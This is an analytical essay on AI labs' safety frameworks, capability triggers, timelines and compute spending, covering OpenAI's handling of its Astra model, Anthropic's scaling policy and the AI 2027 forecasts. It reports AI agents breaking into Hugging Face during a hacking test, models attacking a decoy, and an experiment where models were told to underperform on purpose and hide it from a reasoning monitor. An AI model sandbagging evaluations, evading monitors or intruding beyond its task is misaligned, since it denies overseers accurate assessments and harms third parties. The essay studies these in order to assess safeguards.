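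### Whether these methods improve results

The Thames plan is good evidence that triggers and scheduled reviews can change decisions. The agency moved two major deadlines and reopened a choice that it had nearly settled, and it could explain why. No one knows whether London will be safer or spend less than it would have under a conventional plan, because the largest decisions still lie ahead and the two plans can't be tried side by side. Much of the praise comes from people with an interest in the plan. The Environment Agency called its own approach "world-leading", and Brand and Haigh helped create the closure model whose benefits they describe.

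Modeling studies can show when a strategy would stop working. Hall, Harvey and Manning, in *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London*, calculated which sequences of works could protect London until 2300, and found a point at which the city would need mechanical pumps as well as a movable barrier. Such calculations help planners avoid building something that blocks the next step, but they don't show that a real government would take each step on time.

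The experimental evidence is just as limited, because the federal experts who moved toward flexible strategies were only answering a questionnaire. The western US utilities may have got part of the benefit of adaptive planning without a formal system of triggers, by checking recent information before they bought power plants. Organizations that adopt these methods may also be better run to begin with, which would make the methods look more effective than they are.

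A more convincing study would follow many organizations that had written down triggers in advance, and record which thresholds they crossed and what they did in the following year. It would have to include those that abandoned the system. Managers needn't wait for such a study before taking steps that take little time or money. The ferry company can list its assumptions in an afternoon and would lose little if the exercise found nothing, but it should ask for better evidence before paying consultants to run a model thousands of times.

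## Checking AI labs' safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework seems to avoid planning for a single scenario. Its rules have the form "if a model can do X, the developer must do Y", so nobody has to predict when a model will be able to do X. A researcher who expects AI to automate serious cyberattacks next year and a colleague who expects it in 2040 can agree on the rule. The Thames plan and Pierre Massé's conditional decisions work in a similar way.

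This is a good argument for writing rules without first settling on a forecast, but it leaves out the time needed to prepare the safeguards those rules require. A lab that never estimates when it will need them may not be ready. Suppose a lab's tests give a warning six months before its models become dangerous, and the necessary safeguard takes nine months to build. If the lab starts work at the warning, it will later have to stop development for three months or continue without the safeguard. To avoid that choice, it has to start before the warning, which means acting on a forecast.

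A lab also has to decide which safeguards to work out in detail. If managers expect their models to stay at a moderate level of danger for a few years, they will naturally write thorough rules for that level and leave the next one for later. The framework then has a baseline even though it contains no dates, and a reader can find it by checking which responses the lab worked out in advance.

### OpenAI's rules for High and Critical capabilities

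The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). It sets two thresholds in each area. A High capability makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and a Critical one opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

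These are the rules for cybersecurity. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Develop zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
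| When safeguards apply | Before release, with some during development | During development, whatever the plans for release |
| Prepared response | Security controls, protection against misuse, and protection against misaligned behavior in large internal deployments | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI added an appendix of illustrative safeguards and security controls for High capability but had no comparable list for Critical capability. Zach Stein-Perlman criticized this the same month in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, writing that OpenAI "hasn't yet figured out" how to respond at that level.

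OpenAI could fairly reply that halting is the most cautious response available. It is also hard to design safeguards for an ability that no model has yet had. The weakness is that OpenAI itself decides what a Critical standard requires, and therefore when the halt can end, while the halt is costing it money. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

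*OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg item (Coulton, 2025), reported that at the end of 2025 the company was working on the assumption that new models could reach High. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it could no longer rule out Critical. If a Critical safeguard took more than six months to build, OpenAI would have had to start on it before reaching High to have it ready by then.

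### How OpenAI responded to Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was not involved. But on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

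The framework's rule, which a reader might have expected to require a complete halt, may not strictly have applied, because OpenAI had only failed to rule out the capability. Acting on a suspicion was more cautious than waiting for proof. But the company could set new requirements and keep working wherever it already met them, which is less reassuring because a halt on those terms may not stop much.

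On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a larger interruption, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other Astra workloads were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems.

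Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical threshold, and said this was the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, has a different emphasis, describing the two weeks as a pause after the Hugging Face incident to make the training systems more secure. But OpenAI had told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

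Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the dates of the pause, so an outsider can't tell whether it began before or after the August 7 warning. This matters for the check on Triggers because a company whose agents have just broken into another company's computers would probably stop some work even without a framework. The slowdown on Astra is better evidence that the written rule had an effect, because no accident involving Astra had forced OpenAI to act.

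OpenAI also wrote a complete trigger that summer, with an indicator, a threshold, an owner and an action. Automated monitors examine what its models do and, where possible, how they reason. If the monitors identify a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

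OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 but kept holding back some smaller experimental ones. On September 1 it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The company had left its response to Critical capabilities open for almost 16 months, then settled on one in the 27 days between the first warning and the release.

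OpenAI could have argued that Astra was only High. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser without expert guidance, but that version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. To its credit, OpenAI chose the rating that required stronger safeguards.

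### The safeguards at release

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and the company's other posts describe these main protections:

- OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, it refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. For accounts that looked risky, OpenAI set the model to refuse a wider range of requests.
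- Monitors check for unauthorized actions whenever a customer's copy of Astra uses tools, and can stop the task.
- Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and required each new one to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

The company also gave Astra the hardest ExploitGym tasks along with a decoy, a piece of surrounding infrastructure that the model could attack instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoy in 56% of these tests when run without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. A week after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

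OpenAI's leaders approved the release based on an internal Safeguards Report. The company published a summary and withheld details that might help attackers. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders can't see everything behind OpenAI's published conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient.

Astra also exposed a general problem with conditional rules. A rule that begins "if a model can do X" depends on a test of X, and a capable model might fail the test on purpose. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and each cut its accuracy from about 85% to 69%. It then told them to avoid detection. A monitor reading their written reasoning had caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes, but it caught fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to underperform.

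The models did this because they were told to, so the experiment measures ability and is not evidence that Astra underperformed in its real tests. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed.

For models that might hide their abilities, the framework suggests using a cautious upper estimate of the test score. OpenAI already does something similar when a model refuses to answer. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. Counting its refusals as correct raised the score to 90%. This adjustment relies on refusals being easy to see, so it would miss deliberately wrong answers, which look like ordinary mistakes.

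### What OpenAI has changed since August

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices."

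OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new Preparedness Framework among its announcements from October 7 to November 9. The company was still using the old levels on November 17, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both models were Critical for cybersecurity and that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement.

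OpenAI says the framework worked. It cites the delays as evidence that it will slow down when its protections are insufficient, and says the same policy had already guided it as it approached High biological capability in 2025. Stein-Perlman's criticism is also well supported, because OpenAI was still working out its response to Critical capabilities when it needed one. The two views are compatible, because the framework made OpenAI look for the danger and act on it, but the company had prepared in detail only for the level it expected to reach first.

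OpenAI is now doing better on biology. Astra did not exceed any of the company's four tests for Critical biological capability, but OpenAI is already developing four detailed scenarios for that level. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, who helped extend its list of possible safeguards.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, one sign of Critical capability in self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains this for several months. If OpenAI waited for three months of such progress, it would have about three new generations before the rule applied. An earlier sign is an AI research scientist better than any human, but the prepared response is again to halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards.

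OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists sections on tests for Critical biological and cyber capabilities, but its only section on self-improvement tests is for High. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reviews a section of the card on threat modeling for self-improvement, so OpenAI has begun to study the problem. Because a model is already at High, a safeguard that takes a year to build may already be late.

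### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic started with an explicit set of scenarios. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) described three cases for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, and what the company would do in each:

| Case | How hard safety is | Anthropic's role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main problems are misuse and social disruption | Speed up beneficial uses and deal with those problems |
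| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find the risks, and develop and spread safe ways to train powerful models |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can reliably control systems more capable than people | Collect evidence of this, warn the world and help prevent the development of dangerous AI |

Anthropic warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so it said it should assume it might be in the pessimistic scenario unless it had enough evidence otherwise. This rule is unusual, and it is sensible because it stops managers from dropping the worst scenario when their only reason is that nothing has gone wrong yet.

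The intermediate case has had the most influence on Anthropic's plans. It fits most of the research program in *Core Views*, such as work on understanding what happens inside a model. It also fits the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework, first published in September 2023. That policy set stricter safeguards for more dangerous models through AI Safety Levels (ASLs), on the assumption that someone could develop adequate safeguards for each level. The optimistic case needed little separate preparation because work on misuse is useful in all three cases.

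Anthropic never set a trigger for the pessimistic case. *Core Views* does not specify what finding would convince the company that safety is unsolvable, or who would make that judgment. The closest substitute was a promise in the early scaling policy to pause training if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. But pausing until safeguards catch up is still a plan for the intermediate case, because it assumes that they can.

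Like OpenAI, Anthropic worked out the nearest safety levels in detail. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, saying it would better understand the necessary safeguards as models approached those levels. In May 2025 it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

In February 2026, version 3 of the policy replaced this system of fixed levels. Anthropic gave three main reasons. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. And a single company might need government help to meet the requirements for the highest levels, such as protecting a model against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

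Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap with dated goals.

Anthropic's commitments in Appendix A depend on what its competitors do. It promises to match or exceed their safety efforts, and to delay development if it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. It makes no equivalent promise to delay if it is not leading.

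Version 3 of Anthropic's policy includes a real plan for a second scenario, because its promise to delay depends on whether Anthropic is ahead. The 2024 version also mentioned competitors, but in an exception to a general promise to pause. It said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

The strongest commitment applies in the easier situation, when a lab has a clear lead. If three labs with equally dangerous models are within a month of one another and have all adopted this rule, none has a clear lead, so none has to delay, even when all three believe the risk is significant. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead and how large the risk is.

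Anthropic's defense is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. This is a serious argument if competitors would carry on as before, but it is weaker if a pause would persuade them to slow down or give governments a reason to act. OpenAI's two-week pause in August was too short to show what competitors would do during a long one.

### Google DeepMind's assumptions

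Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, states its assumptions more openly than most planners. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, assumes that developers will continue to build AI in broadly the current way, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms, and that AI's abilities will not stop improving at the human level. It treats the arrival date of very powerful AI as uncertain but 2030 or earlier as plausible, so it favors safety measures that the lab could introduce quickly if necessary.

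The paper also assumes roughly continuous progress. Shah and colleagues don't expect capabilities to jump suddenly while the computing power and research effort behind them increase gradually. This assumption is load-bearing in Dewar's sense because, if it holds, researchers can find problems in weaker models and fix them before stronger ones arrive.

Continuity in this sense does not guarantee much time to respond to a warning. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, the company aimed to test models each time effective computing power had grown sixfold. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. If that growth takes a year, researchers have a year to respond before the next test, but if AI speeds up research so that it takes two months, they have only two months, even though progress is just as smooth relative to computing power.

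The paper has no comparably detailed plan for what to do if continuity fails altogether, but part of its main plan would still help. Shah and colleagues want to train models to be safe, and also to limit what a model can do through monitoring, access controls and computer security in case that training fails. A lab that already had these controls would be better off after a jump in capabilities than one that didn't. But engineers would have tested the controls on weaker models, and they might no longer work.

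The monitor that caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes missed most of Astra's, so a lab that had tested it only on Sol would have been badly misled about Astra. The AI Security Institute also estimated that, without writing out its reasoning, Sol could solve mathematics problems requiring up to 3.6 minutes of work and Astra could solve ones requiring up to 30.9 minutes, although it cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. These results do not prove that progress was discontinuous, because the comparison does not account for how much computing power or research went into each model.

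Google DeepMind's framework deals with part of this problem by setting an alert threshold for each dangerous capability, below the level at which the danger begins, so that staff have time to prepare. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, the company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. The alert works well if the next model is only a little more capable, but after a large jump, a model could pass both the alert threshold and the danger level between two tests.

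The third version of the framework, from September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. It also extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The extension is useful because a model that accelerates research could shorten the time between warnings before the company sells it.

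### Results of the five checks

The table uses only public information. "Not visible" means that a lab might pass, but an outsider has no good way to find out.

| Check | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Decisions | Pass: it slowed work on Astra, although the Hugging Face break-in contributed | Pass: it applied ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 without proof that they were necessary | Partial: it sped up work on safeguards after an alert |
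| Reserves | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Triggers | Pass for High; partial for Critical, where the halt had no defined end | Pass for ASL-3; partial in version 3, where the delay depends on its own view of the race | Partial: it has early alerts, but decides much of the response after they occur |
| Revision | Partial: it changed its practices in August, but was still rewriting the framework in late September | Pass: it changed the content and gave reasons, although it also gave up a promise | Pass for the list of risks; no detailed plan for a sudden jump |

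The labs do best on the checks they can pass by publishing a policy. The blank rows concern whether a lab has the money and capacity to follow its own rules. A reserve might be enough cash to survive a six-month halt, or computing power that managers could switch from training to safety work without breaking a contract. OpenAI's spending on monitoring does not count as a reserve, because its current models already require that spending.

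Outsiders may soon see a little more. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They could show whether the safeguards perform as OpenAI describes. To fill in the blank rows, they would also need to see the budget and training schedule, and to ask which items would change if the next model reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement.

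## Checking AI labs' timelines and spending plans

AI labs keep their budgets and training schedules private, but they publish some target dates and sign contracts that become public. These give an idea of which future a lab is planning for. That future could be the middle of its forecast, an early scenario it can't rule out, or one in which revenue arrives in time to pay its bills.

A lab can have good reasons to use different dates in different plans. Suppose its forecasters give even odds that AI will be able to automate AI research by 2028. If finishing safeguards late would be far worse than finishing them early, the readiness-date rule puts the safety deadline well before 2028. For data centers, building early may be the more expensive mistake, because the lab pays for chips before it has customers for them. In that case the rule puts their date after 2028. Both dates can therefore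 follow from the same forecast. It would be more worrying if the safeguards were due after the data centers.

### Safety goals with dates

Anthropic publishes its dated safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the version of May 5, 2026, the company called it plausible "as soon as early 2027" that AI could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically speed it up. These were its goals at that point:

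| Goal | Target date |
|---|---|
| Policy proposals for managing AI risk across the industry | July 1, 2026 |
| "Moonshot" research on unconventional security methods | September 2026 |
| Systematic checks that models behave as Anthropic intends | October 1, 2026 |
| Better internal testing of safeguards against misuse | January 1, 2027 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 |
| Central records of critical AI development, with AI looking for threats | January 1, 2027 |
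| A large set of ordinary security improvements | July 1, 2027 |

Anthropic expected to have met most of these goals by the time AI could automate research, but its list of those goals leaves out the last row, which covers protecting the models from theft and their training from tampering. If automation came in early 2027, that work could be several months late. The delay would matter less than it sounds, because the goal consists of many small improvements, some of which engineers will finish sooner.

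In March 2025, before early 2027 became the early end of its range, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written later that year, put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, using its own definition of the term. Someone who accepted that figure could still defend early 2027 as a deadline for safeguards, because the readiness-date rule makes it the right deadline if each year the safeguards are late is about 16 times as bad as each year they are early. That ratio isn't extreme for a lab that might lose control of its models or have them stolen.

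The roadmap also shows how Anthropic revises its goals. In May it moved the first phase of the moonshot research from May 15 to September 30. Anthropic explained that it wanted the same resources for the security improvements in the last row, which it thought would do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks, one of the more ambitious ideas, could work within the next year or two. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met its goal for internal testing on October 6, almost three months early. Later that month it added a goal about the speed of AI development, with a policy framework due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

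Google DeepMind relies less on dates and more on safety measures it could introduce quickly, which lets it wait for better evidence. This approach suits monitoring software much better than a secure data center, which takes years to build.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk and estimate when they expect to have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions. This is better than asking for a single year, but a range of dates passes the check on Numbers only if someone works out a second budget or schedule from it.

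Developers send these estimates to the EU's AI Office and need not publish them in full. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, which it said covers the EU code and a similar California law. The announcement lists topics such as risk assessment, security and incident response but gives no dates for future capabilities. If OpenAI follows the code, European officials have its estimate, while the public has only its research targets.

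### OpenAI's research targets

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two internal goals: an AI system that could work like a research intern by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might fail completely at these goals. A company may choose a date it has only a 20% chance of meeting in order to hurry its staff, so a target like this is neither a median nor a mode of its forecast.

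OpenAI seems to have come close to the first date. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached High capability in self-improvement, which OpenAI had defined as roughly like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

The second date matters for safety planning because an AI research scientist better than any human would be a sign of Critical capability. An automated researcher could be useful without being that good, so OpenAI might meet its target and stay below the Critical level for a while. But if it expects to succeed by March 2028, it should start work by March 2027 on any safeguard that takes a year. Altman didn't give a date for the safeguards.

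Altman's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* was closer to an exploratory scenario set. It considers whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that is generally smarter than people) will come soon or late, and whether the "takeoff" from there to much more powerful systems will be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations. They thought that if AGI came soon, developers could coordinate more easily and there would be fewer spare chips for a sudden advance to exploit. They also thought a slow takeoff would leave more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

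OpenAI could bring AGI closer by working faster, but it couldn't then ensure a slow takeoff. The argument about spare chips has also become weaker as companies build far more data centers. In late 2025, Altman described commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the following years for about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. If an AI learned to do research well, OpenAI could use much of that capacity to run copies of it. The essay explains why OpenAI prefers a short timeline with a slow takeoff, but a safety plan would also have to cover a short timeline with a fast takeoff.

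### How much compute to buy

In a February 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in unusual detail how he thinks about buying computing power. He said Anthropic's revenue had grown from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025 (The Decoder, 2026). Another two years of tenfold growth would bring it to about $1 trillion in 2027. Because a data center takes one to two years to build and reserve, he would have to order computing power for 2027 well before he knew whether the revenue would arrive.

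Suppose he ordered $1 trillion of compute for 2027. The possible results are:

| Revenue growth | Revenue in 2027 | Gap between revenue and the compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1 trillion | None |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even with revenue of $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Fortune (2026) reported that he would rather buy less and risk running short. He also told Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". His forecasts have therefore been off by about as much as it would take to bankrupt the company.

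The readiness-date rule doesn't fully cover this case, because bankruptcy is a sudden and final loss, but it helps explain why he can believe that very powerful AI will probably arrive soon and still buy compute as if the money will come later. His spending is therefore poor evidence of his forecast, since a less confident executive with more cash might place the same order.

His caution is relative, as Anthropic's contracts are still very large. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes the prospectus that the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and its commitments came to as much as $750 billion including leases on chips. It owes much of this money no matter how little its customers use its models. Most of its revenue comes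 from customers who pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed by contract to only about $10.8 billion of future business, or about 2% of Anthropic's cloud commitments.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk in the filing. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", it wrote, to generate the cash for these commitments, although it also expected its growth rate to decline. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. That pace would multiply revenue by about 4.4 in a year, slightly below the fivefold rate in Amodei's warning. Mowshowitz thought growth was probably picking up again in the fourth quarter.

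These figures make it hard to dismiss the third answer, that labs plan around the date their business needs. Anthropic's contracts require sales to keep growing fast, though they don't require AI to automate research by a particular year. Mowshowitz reads the filing as going further, saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A prospectus is partly a sales document and partly a list of everything that could go wrong, so it may exaggerate both the company's prospects and its risks, but the managers who would have to order a halt still signed the contracts.

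Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Spread evenly over five years, the $475 billion would come to about $8 billion a month, so Anthropic could pay its cloud bills through a six-month halt even without revenue. A halt in training also wouldn't stop it from selling its existing models. These funds don't quite pass the check on Reserves, because Anthropic already plans to spend them in the baseline. A halt would leave it with less to spend on the computing it planned to buy.

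Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is a better example of flexibility. According to InterCapital, an investment firm citing SpaceX's share filing, the price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and a clause lets either side leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could pay up to $45 billion over the full term, but if the clause still applies, it is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. SpaceX can also leave, so the clause makes both Anthropic's supply and its costs less certain.

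Directors' authority to accept a delay can also serve as a reserve. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. This gives them legal room to accept an expensive delay. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, but according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust.

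### "AI 2027" and its readers

A forecast can also become a baseline for people who had no part in making it. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on April 3, 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate programming, then AI research, and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. It has two endings, one in which the leading companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their best guess and aimed for predictive accuracy, but also described it as one of many possible futures.

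In November 2025, the AI 2027 team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year (the mode) at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team tried to show what it considered most likely, and that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

The difference partly reflects how long the scenario took to write. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians of Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, for the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task:

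| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begun) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the group started writing. By the time it published, he had moved to 2028, but the title kept the old date. This problem is familiar to most organizations with a yearly budget, whose planners often finish a document after the assumption behind it has changed.

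Newspapers reported the date as a confident prediction. When the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published later forecasts, several newspapers said it had postponed its prediction, but they were comparing the old mode with a new median. Counting from the middle of each year, Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 is almost three and a half years after the mode of 2027 and about two and a half years after his earlier median. His forecast had moved a long way, but about a year of the reported change came from comparing two different statistics.

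Some of the confusion was predictable, because a year in the title encourages readers to check the scenario against that date, and no similarly detailed scenarios had been published to compete with it. The group could have reduced the confusion by putting a probability next to the title, such as the chance each author gave to 2027 or earlier. But a detailed story about one year also gave critics something definite to test. Few planners go back and grade their scenarios, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's measurable predictions with results and finds that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%.

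### Forecasts that moved out and back

The group's dates moved earlier again during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has reached that milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier and added new methods, including one based on how much AI was speeding up programmers.

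A much larger change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their separate methods gave arrival dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

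The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had extensive access to the company's data. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (on a multiplicative scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). They calculated that this put Anthropic five months ahead of "AI 2027", although the earlier grading had found that progress on other measures was behind the scenario.

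Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. Forecasters should change their minds after a surprise of that size. But Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. METR also found that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The account from people who saw the data is therefore serious evidence, but its margin of error is unusually wide.

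Someone who had planned on Kokotajlo's median would have postponed their deadline by more than two years and then brought it forward again, all within 19 months. An early deadline would have moved less. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, with a median of 2030, gave a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, the most likely year. By the readiness-date rule, a planner who thought being ready a year late was at least 2.7 times as bad as being ready a year early would have had no reason to set a deadline later than 2028.

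### Whether Anthropic changed its plans

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the company's statements about this threshold. In an earlier version of its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, but said it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic said it had decided that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

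Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic acted on a forecast instead of waiting for a test whose warning might come too late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold, so Anthropic may still have been late.

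*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. The pause changed the content of the company's plans as well as the dates. It also went further than the filing had suggested, since Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The pause and the new goal on the speed of development together pass the check on Revision.

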